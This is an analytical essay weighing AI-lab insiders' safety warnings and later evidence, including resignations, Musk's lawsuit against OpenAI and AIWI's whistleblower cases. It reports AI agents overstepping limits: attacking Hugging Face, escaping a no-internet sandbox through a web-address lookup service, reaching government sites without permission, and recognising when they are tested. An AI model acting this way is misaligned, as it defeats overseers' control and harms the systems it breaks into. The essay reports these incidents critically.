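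It is harder to judge whether the companies are acting irresponsibly. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, after their models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

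Given that admission, Coxon's accusation should not be read as a claim that he caught Anthropic skipping safety tests, though someone who saw only the first post might think so. Stanciuc (2026) summarises his argument more accurately in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*: the safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure on it, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.

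Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is stronger evidence than anything Coxon wrote on this point, because Hubinger is responsible for the work. Marks described the nearest thing to a plan, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. Coxon thinks continuing on that basis is reckless, while Hubinger stayed and wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best". They seem to agree on most of the facts but disagree about what a responsible person should do.

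Neither company immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the posts. The public therefore learned what Anthropic's staff thought mostly from individuals, and Marks said he was not writing on the company's behalf.

### What he saw himself

Critics complained that Coxon gave no specifics. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed nothing private. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was not exposing secrets.

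The critics are largely right that the posts were a warning rather than a disclosure. But the lack of documents is only weak evidence against Coxon, because publishing internal emails could have breached a confidentiality agreement, and American whistleblower law would not have protected him. Forlini also complains that Coxon proposed nothing, but Coxon did propose a temporary ban.

Coxon told Axios in an interview that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, a good test result may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. He also told the Wall Street Journal that people inside the labs commonly talk of "crunch time" and the "endgame", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Many colleagues could confirm or deny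 both statements, but the second describes a mood and would reveal little about safety even if everyone confirmed it.

### Why agreement does little for the forecast

Hubinger's reply is direct evidence of what he and some of his colleagues believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose there was a 30% chance that he would write such a reply if many Anthropic staff feared extinction, and a 1% chance if hardly any did. The reply would then favor the first possibility by a likelihood ratio of 30, enough to raise a reader's confidence in it from 50% to 97%.

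The weight of Hubinger's forecast as evidence depends on how likely he would be to hold and publish it if AI were not going to kill everyone. He might well do so anyway, because experts often fear things that never happen. If the chance were 30% when AI was going to kill everyone and 20% when it was not, the ratio would be only 1.5, and a reader who started at 10% would move to 14%. Marks's and Benton's views would add even less, since they work at the same company and have seen much of the same evidence.

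Lambert gives a reason to keep that ratio low when he writes that people at the labs, Anthropic especially, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. But that is a single second-hand anecdote. Lambert concedes that the same lab researchers have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do. Their opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's, particularly because they see unreleased models.

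Lambert, by contrast, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will prevent an intelligence explosion. A reader of his newsletter objected that the Hugging Face agents had already escaped control without any self-improvement. That seems a fair reply to the idea that loss of control requires superintelligence, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

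Even the most alarmed insiders give different estimates. Coxon thinks a loss of control is more likely than not, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner puts an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Hubinger puts extinction at more than 10%. These numbers are not directly comparable because people could survive a loss of control or a takeover. According to Crowdfund Insider, Coxon also told the Journal that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027. That date allows a check, provided people agree beforehand on what would count as losing control.

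### Publicity, allies and motive

Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted and gave several interviews afterwards. The other claims about coordination are less certain.

On 24 September Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with outside organisations. It cited unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) repeated the claim on the forum Free Republic. The next day *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) covered it for the conservative site RedState. Both pieces repeat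 the Pirate Wires claim, so all three count as one report.

Someone who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests might hire a publicist, so an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. If the firm was booking interviews for him before 8 September, the denial looks much less credible. The firm's contract or its first emails to broadcasters could show when it started working for him.

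Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, makes a broader allegation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism network before he worked at either lab and that the network helped stage his exit. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize AI risk. Goertzel nevertheless calls Coxon's fears heartfelt and his technical ability real. Lambert guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance, but calls this normal practice and thinks nobody foresaw how far the posts would spread.

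The size of the audience proves little about coordination. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good argument that publicists didn't create the whole reaction, but they could still have helped to start it. The audience also doesn't make Coxon more credible than earlier critics. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had meanwhile turned against data centres. Coxon gave Wired a similar explanation.

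Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and his accusations could lower its value. He has talked about becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditor, and fame would help with either. On balance, his finances suggest that he is sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

None of this affects the claim about beliefs, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it for themselves. A false denial about the PR firm would weaken claims that rest on Coxon's word alone, such as his description of how staff check code. If Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AI long before he joined a lab, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw inside alarmed him.

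### The political response

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation had largely motivated the bill Cruz was negotiating with Senators Klobuchar and Thune.

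The claim about the bill comes from unnamed people close to the talks. Congress was already reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, and on 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Coxon's posts probably added urgency to an existing debate.

The same caution applies to the companies' leaders. Days after the posts, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But two days before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued for voluntary steps to slow down and for binding rules. President Trump, by contrast, called fears about AI a "hoax" and in late September signed an agreement with the companies that relies on voluntary steps.

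### The testimony of 5 October

Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council at a hearing on a package of AI bills. Daniel Kokotajlo and Turner testified by video under subpoena, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Council Speaker Julie Menin called the witnesses whistleblowers and invited other lab employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred.

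Most of what Coxon said repeated his posts and interviews. He made his forecast more definite, saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", but gave no new evidence for it. He also described his last work at Anthropic as an attempt to "automate" himself. This is a first-hand account of an attempt at the self-improvement he had warned about, but it doesn't show how close he came to succeeding.

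Coxon's most useful addition was the claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) gives no team, date or resulting failure for this claim. Still, a company could largely confirm or refute it by publishing how much of its AI-written code a person reviews before use, and how often those reviews catch mistakes.

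Turner's evidence was easier to check. He said he had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed before the executives had finished evaluating them. The emails and the date of the contract would show whether this is true. Turner had already made the story public in July, though it was new to the council. Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI for taking days to notice what its agents had done to Hugging Face, but he had left the company two years earlier, so he could not have witnessed it as an employee.

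The companies' representatives stressed their commitment to safety. When Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But Dwyer also said companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Hubinger had written four weeks earlier that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so it would have been useful for the council to ask each company whether it could make that case for the model it was training.

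One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon would probably have received nothing under this bill for his warnings, because he had not accused either company of breaking a law.

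## Claims about commercial practices and what was later confirmed

Most of Coxon's claims are too recent to have been fully tested. There has been more time to check several older accusations against AI companies, and some former OpenAI insiders had to repeat theirs under oath at a trial in spring 2026.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team. Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May 2024 that after resigning, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also accused OpenAI's leaders of giving his team too few resources and too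 little say over the company's work. Altman thanked him for his contributions and did not dispute his criticisms.

The complaint about resources can be compared with OpenAI's promise, unlike the remark about shiny products, which is a judgement of culture. Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it never got what OpenAI had pledged. According to Quartz, leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips that train and run AI models, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Quartz was relaying Fortune's reporting, so the two articles count as one source.

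Almost two years later, a New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The magazine's reporters may have spoken to some of the same former staff as Fortune, so the figure may not be fully independent corroboration of Fortune's report. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing time it allocated to the team each month.

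Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team, which had existed for less than a year, and would fold its work into other research. OpenAI's promise covered four years, so it could have defended giving the team little at first by saying that much more would come later. But the team could hardly receive the rest of its share once it had been dissolved.

Leike soon joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation. That is a weak reason to doubt his complaint, because others have since supported it in detail.

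### Shortened safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time spent on safety tests of its flagship models from months to days. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which summarises 16 disclosures in the press, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the testing, including one who had tested the o3 model.

Testers also said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier six-month test. If so, a test lasting a few days could easily miss something similar. They added that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. Even a six-month test of an early version can miss a fault that appears later in development.

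According to AIWI, METR corroborated the report, though AIWI does not specify which claims METR supported. As an outside evaluator, METR could confirm how long it had been given to test a model, but it would not necessarily know how long OpenAI's own staff had spent.

Eight sources are much stronger evidence than one, especially when they include someone who did the testing, but they could have worked closely together and formed the same impression from the same meetings. A shorter test may also have been just as thorough if OpenAI had automated it. AIWI's summary does not include OpenAI's answer. The most informative answer would have been a list of which version of each model OpenAI tested, for how long, and with how many people.

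The main claim is well supported, but outsiders still cannot tell how much OpenAI weakened the tests by shortening them. The company was free to shorten them in 2025, but a similar disclosure today could lead to an investigation under SB 53 if the company's framework required the longer tests.

### Meta's chatbot policy and Grok's sexual content

An accusation against Meta had the clearest outcome. In August 2025 Reuters, whose source was an anonymous Meta employee, published details of a 200-page internal document that let the company's chatbots engage children "romantically or sensually". According to AIWI, Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was real and revised it. Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies.

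Meta admitted that the document existed, so nobody had to take the employee's word for it. The document shows what Meta permitted, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations.

In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for child sexual abuse material, and that Grok had sometimes produced it. The workers had seen the requests themselves because their job was to review and label such exchanges. But they would have learned little from this work about what senior managers knew or decided.

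According to AIWI's summary, xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of such material. Other companies sent about 67,000 reports involving AI that year. The centre has its own records, so a reader need not rely on the workers for the xAI figure. AIWI's heading links the workers' accounts to "zero reports made to authorities", but a figure for 2024 cannot show whether xAI reported anything the workers saw in 2025.

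On 2 February 2026 the Washington Post published accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, who also disclosed internal documents. AIWI lists several claims from the article:

- Safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could be used to make child sexual abuse material.
- xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025.
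- Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people in pictures.
- Musk pressed staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people use the product.

Anyone with access to Grok can test the claim about undressing by making the same requests and counting the results. By the time the article appeared, Grok's sexual deepfakes had caused a public scandal and investigations in several countries. The workers who spoke in September had described part of the problem about three months before that scandal, which makes their account more credible.

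The size of the safety team is less certain. A staff list would help, but people could still disagree about whether to count X's content moderators or engineers who worked on safety part-time. The warnings to management would be easier to confirm if the emails became public. AIWI's heading also refers to Musk's "strategic decision" to make Grok a "porn generator", which is a claim about his intentions. Pressure to keep users active longer is consistent with that claim but has many other explanations.

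AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices among the results of the Post's story. The raid came within days of the story, and police usually need longer than that to prepare one, so the story probably did not cause it.

### The resignations of February 2026

Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. Two of them, Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma, gave reasons that are difficult to confirm or refute.

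Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT, and announced her decision in the New York Times. She compared OpenAI's direction to Facebook's and wrote that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor". The advertising was public, so she did not need inside knowledge to object to it. Her essay is best read as an objection to the policy and a forecast that the company will eventually exploit what people tell ChatGPT in private.

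The forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Researchers could check part of it by asking ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without advertising and seeing whether the answers begin to favour advertisers. They could not see from outside how OpenAI uses old conversations to choose advertisements. An employee who worked on that system could reveal much more than Hitzig's essay did.

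Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter saying that he worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry. He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not tie these pressures to any decision, date or person that anyone could investigate, though the remark sounds like an accusation.

Anthropic weakened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month, but the timing alone does not show that Sharma, who left out the specifics, was alluding to it. Coxon later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. This does not contradict Sharma, since people can feel pressure and resist it.

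### What changed under oath

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI. Several of his witnesses had held senior positions at OpenAI.

One of the most specific accusations concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told the board the company's lawyers had approved the model, and that a lawyer denied this. The reporter, Keach Hagey, drew on more than 250 interviews, some of them anonymous. At the trial, the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to AI Directory, she testified that Altman had falsely told her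 a new model did not need to go before the company's safety board.

Murati's testimony is better evidence than the Journal's account because she gave her name, described a conversation she had taken part in, and could be prosecuted for knowingly lying about it. Her version differs slightly from the Journal's, which described what Altman told the board rather than what he told her. He may have said similar things to both.

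SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, reports similar deposition testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former board member, who said Altman had wrongly cited legal advice about the model. But McCauley may have learned this from Murati or from Sutskever, who had sent her dozens of pages of complaints about Altman. Unless Altman made the claim to her directly, her testimony adds little to Murati's. A message from the legal department would be better evidence than either woman's testimony.

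Musk's lawyers paid a third witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how charities should be run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had misled people about it, and he said no board could accept that. He was not there to say whether it had happened, so his testimony does not confirm it. Piedmont Exedra reports that his fees had so far come to between $300,000 and $375,000.

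Murati's testimony also included facts that helped Altman. She said he had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she had pressed the board to justify its decision more fully. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise OpenAI, so her testimony in Altman's favour makes the rest of her account more believable.

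Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on a team that studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, also gave evidence that helped both sides. She testified that the company had become more focused on products, that it had dissolved both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her own team had left instead of taking other jobs there. Her testimony supports what Leike, who worked on a different team, had written two years earlier.

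But Campbell had also signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. She said she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She also acknowledged that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. A resignation post would have had no reason to mention the letter or the comparison with xAI.

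OpenAI had to be more precise in testimony than in its press statements. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety, according to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026) for The Verge. He said that other teams were continuing some of the dissolved teams' research, which implies that some of it had stopped. He also said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", which contradicts any claim that it never tries to slow a launch. His testimony doesn't show whether safety work has shrunk relative to the company, because that would require safety and total headcounts from earlier years.

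*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that several witnesses disputed the accusation that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. Musk claimed more broadly that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect stolen a charity. Altman rejected that claim and testified that he struggled to make sense of it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That answer did not address whether he had misled Murati about a safety review.

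### A denial that failed

Musk's testimony is the clearest example of a former insider's account that other evidence contradicted. He denied calling anyone at OpenAI a jackass but conceded he might have said something like "don't be a jackass".

Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, gave a different account in his testimony. He said that Musk announced his departure at a staff meeting in February 2018 and seemed to want to race Google's DeepMind to build highly capable AI. Achiam objected that this sounded reckless, and Musk "snapped and called me a jackass" in front of 50 or 60 people. At the next meeting, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Achiam a trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

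Achiam has sold more than $10 million of OpenAI shares and still owns millions of dollars' worth, so he had a strong interest in the company winning. But his colleagues had made the trophy years before anyone sued, and dozens of people could have contradicted his account of the meeting. Musk's denial is very hard to believe, though he may have forgotten a remark he made eight years earlier.

OpenAI's lawyers also confronted Musk with documents that contradicted other parts of his testimony, according to TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. These contradictions weaken claims that rest on Musk's word alone, but they have little bearing on what Murati or Campbell said, because neither relied on him.

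### What the verdict left undecided

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for two hours. It found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

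OpenAI therefore won the case without a court deciding whether the former insiders were right. The judge had also limited what the trial could examine, telling the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported. The verdict does not prove that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and the court did not adopt the testimony against Altman as a finding.

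Most people know the testimony only through news reports, which sometimes conflict. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the same phrase to her but reports that she was describing Musk. Reuters' version seems more likely, because her other complaints were about how Altman treated his executives, and Musk had left years earlier.

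Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's evidence has a similar problem. It dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, although Fortune had reported its dissolution that May. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have confused two teams. The transcript would show which, and it is the better source for exact dates and phrases.

### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026, two days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

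Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

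OpenAI had already admitted several failures that support his argument. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on 18 August it announced better security for the closed environments where it tests models. On 20 September another agent escaped. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI admitted that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without permission in June.

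An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Robinson that the company will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had indeed paused training twice in less than three months, but both times its agents had already escaped, and repairing safeguards after they fail is exactly the approach Robinson criticised. OpenAI's decision that same week to shelve the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests supports the spokesperson's claim better.

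The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The September escape is hard to reconcile with that assurance because it happened a month after the company strengthened its security for this purpose.

华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, includes two more specific claims. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm during the second escape but did not shut the model down, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Anyone with access to the system's logs could check both the alarm and the delay. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. That claim covers only people he met, and OpenAI could answer it by naming somebody with such experience.

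Robinson had helped to write the rules and reports that he was now calling inadequate. According to the Chinese article, he was still advertising a job on X on 10 September. That suggests he decided to leave quite suddenly, though he may just have kept doing his job until the end. Neither fact proves that OpenAI needs nuclear-style safeguards. That depends on how dangerous its next models will be, which the two sides disagree about.

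### The OpenAI Files as evidence

In June 2025, two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, which they called the "most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns" about how OpenAI was run. "Documented" here means written down in a legal complaint, social media post, open letter or news report. A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, which may be untested.

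Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that much of the material had already been published and that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Files are therefore useful as an index but not as new evidence. Counting Leike's post both on its own and as part of the Files would count the same evidence twice.

The compilers also wanted OpenAI to change its leadership and governance practices, and collected concerns for that purpose. Such a collection can leave out context, as Murati's case shows. According to Nolan, the journalist Karen Hao reported that Murati told colleagues in 2023 she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. People compiling concerns would naturally include that remark, but would have less reason to mention that she had also wanted Altman to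 stay.

### AIWI's anonymous cases as evidence

AIWI's collection covers disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. For most of them, it lists the original news reports, describes the sources and gives the outcome. The number of sources ranges from one, for the report that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT to find leakers, to more than 30, for the report on workers who described abuse material at xAI.

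AIWI acknowledges in *Case Studies* that it did not ask any of the companies to corroborate the accounts. It did invite whistleblowers to review and endorse the case studies about them, so they could correct mistakes, but the companies had no such chance. Some of the original articles may contain companies' replies, but AIWI's summaries usually leave them out.

Not all 16 cases are disclosures by AI company staff. For three of them, AIWI describes the sources mainly as government officials or federal employees, including a former Pentagon contracting official who questioned a contract with xAI. A fourth, about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, relied largely on named non-profit leaders. These four cases provide little evidence about how reliable anonymous AI employees are.

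The summaries contain some errors and exaggerations. AIWI counts six cases about OpenAI and five about xAI, but lists seven and six. It counts two safety teams that OpenAI disbanded in under two years, Superalignment and a seven-person team called Mission Alignment. Campbell's team would be a third, though AIWI may not consider its work safety work. In one heading, AIWI claims that OpenAI "suppressed" research on job losses, but the summary below it describes the company as becoming "more guarded" about publishing such work. AIWI also credits anonymous Meta engineers with revealing a customised benchmark model of Llama 4, but outside researchers had already noticed it in Meta's launch announcement.

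AIWI also reports that all six of its named cases had an impact on the company. But it counts public scrutiny as an impact, and a case that nobody noticed could not have entered the collection. The result follows from how AIWI chose and measured the cases, so prospective whistleblowers cannot use it to estimate how likely they are to change anything.

None of this makes the underlying reports false. Anyone citing one should read the original article, find the company's response and check whether anything has changed since.

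### How the claims turned out

The table shows the status of each claim as of early December 2026. "Partly confirmed" means that good evidence supports an important part of the claim, but other parts are uncertain or disputed.

| Claim | Speaker's access | Company's reply | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave Leike's team too few resources | Led the team | Altman thanked him and did not argue | Unnamed sources put its computing power far below the promised 20% | Partly confirmed |
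| Safety at OpenAI took a back seat to products | Led a safety team | As above | Campbell and Robinson broadly agree; Kolter described 200 safety staff and two requests for delays | Open |
| OpenAI cut safety tests from months to days | Eight people familiar with the tests | Not in AIWI's summary | Some support from METR | Partly confirmed |
| Meta's policy allowed "sensual" chats with children | Employee with the document | Confirmed the document and revised it | The document itself | Confirmed |
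| Grok produced child sexual abuse material | Workers who reviewed its output | Not in AIWI's summary | A wider scandal over Grok's sexual images, and official investigations | Partly confirmed |
| xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025 | Former employees with internal documents | Not in AIWI's summary | No public staff list | Open |
| Advertising will lead OpenAI to exploit users' confidences | Research scientist | Introduced the advertising openly | No outcome yet | Open |
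| Sharma felt pressure at Anthropic to set aside what matters most | Senior safety researcher | None known | Nothing specific to check | Open |
| Altman wrongly said a model needed no safety review | Murati, whom he told | Altman denied the lawsuit's broader accusation | Murati's sworn testimony | Partly confirmed |
| Musk never called anyone at OpenAI a jackass | The person accused | OpenAI called a witness who disagreed | Achiam's testimony and the trophy | Contradicted |
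| OpenAI relies on trial and error and takes too little care | Oversaw 12 safety reports | It pauses training when necessary | Repeated escapes that OpenAI has admitted | Partly confirmed |

This table has too few cases to give a reliable accuracy rate, because one decision about what to include can change the result greatly. If "partly confirmed" counts as correct and the open claims are ignored, the insiders were right in six cases out of seven, or 86%. Including the four open claims would lower the figure to 55% if they all proved false, or raise it to 91% if they all proved true. Excluding Musk's denial, which was not an accusation against OpenAI, would leave no failures among the settled claims.

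The cases are also here because they became well known. Editors are more likely to publish an accusation that comes with documents or several witnesses, and AIWI selected its 22 published cases from more than 70. Confirmed claims are also easier to find. Newspapers around the world reported Meta's admission that its policy was real, but a reporter who discovers that a tip is false usually drops the story. Estimating how often AI insiders are right would require recording every accusation when it first appeared and checking each one after a fixed period.
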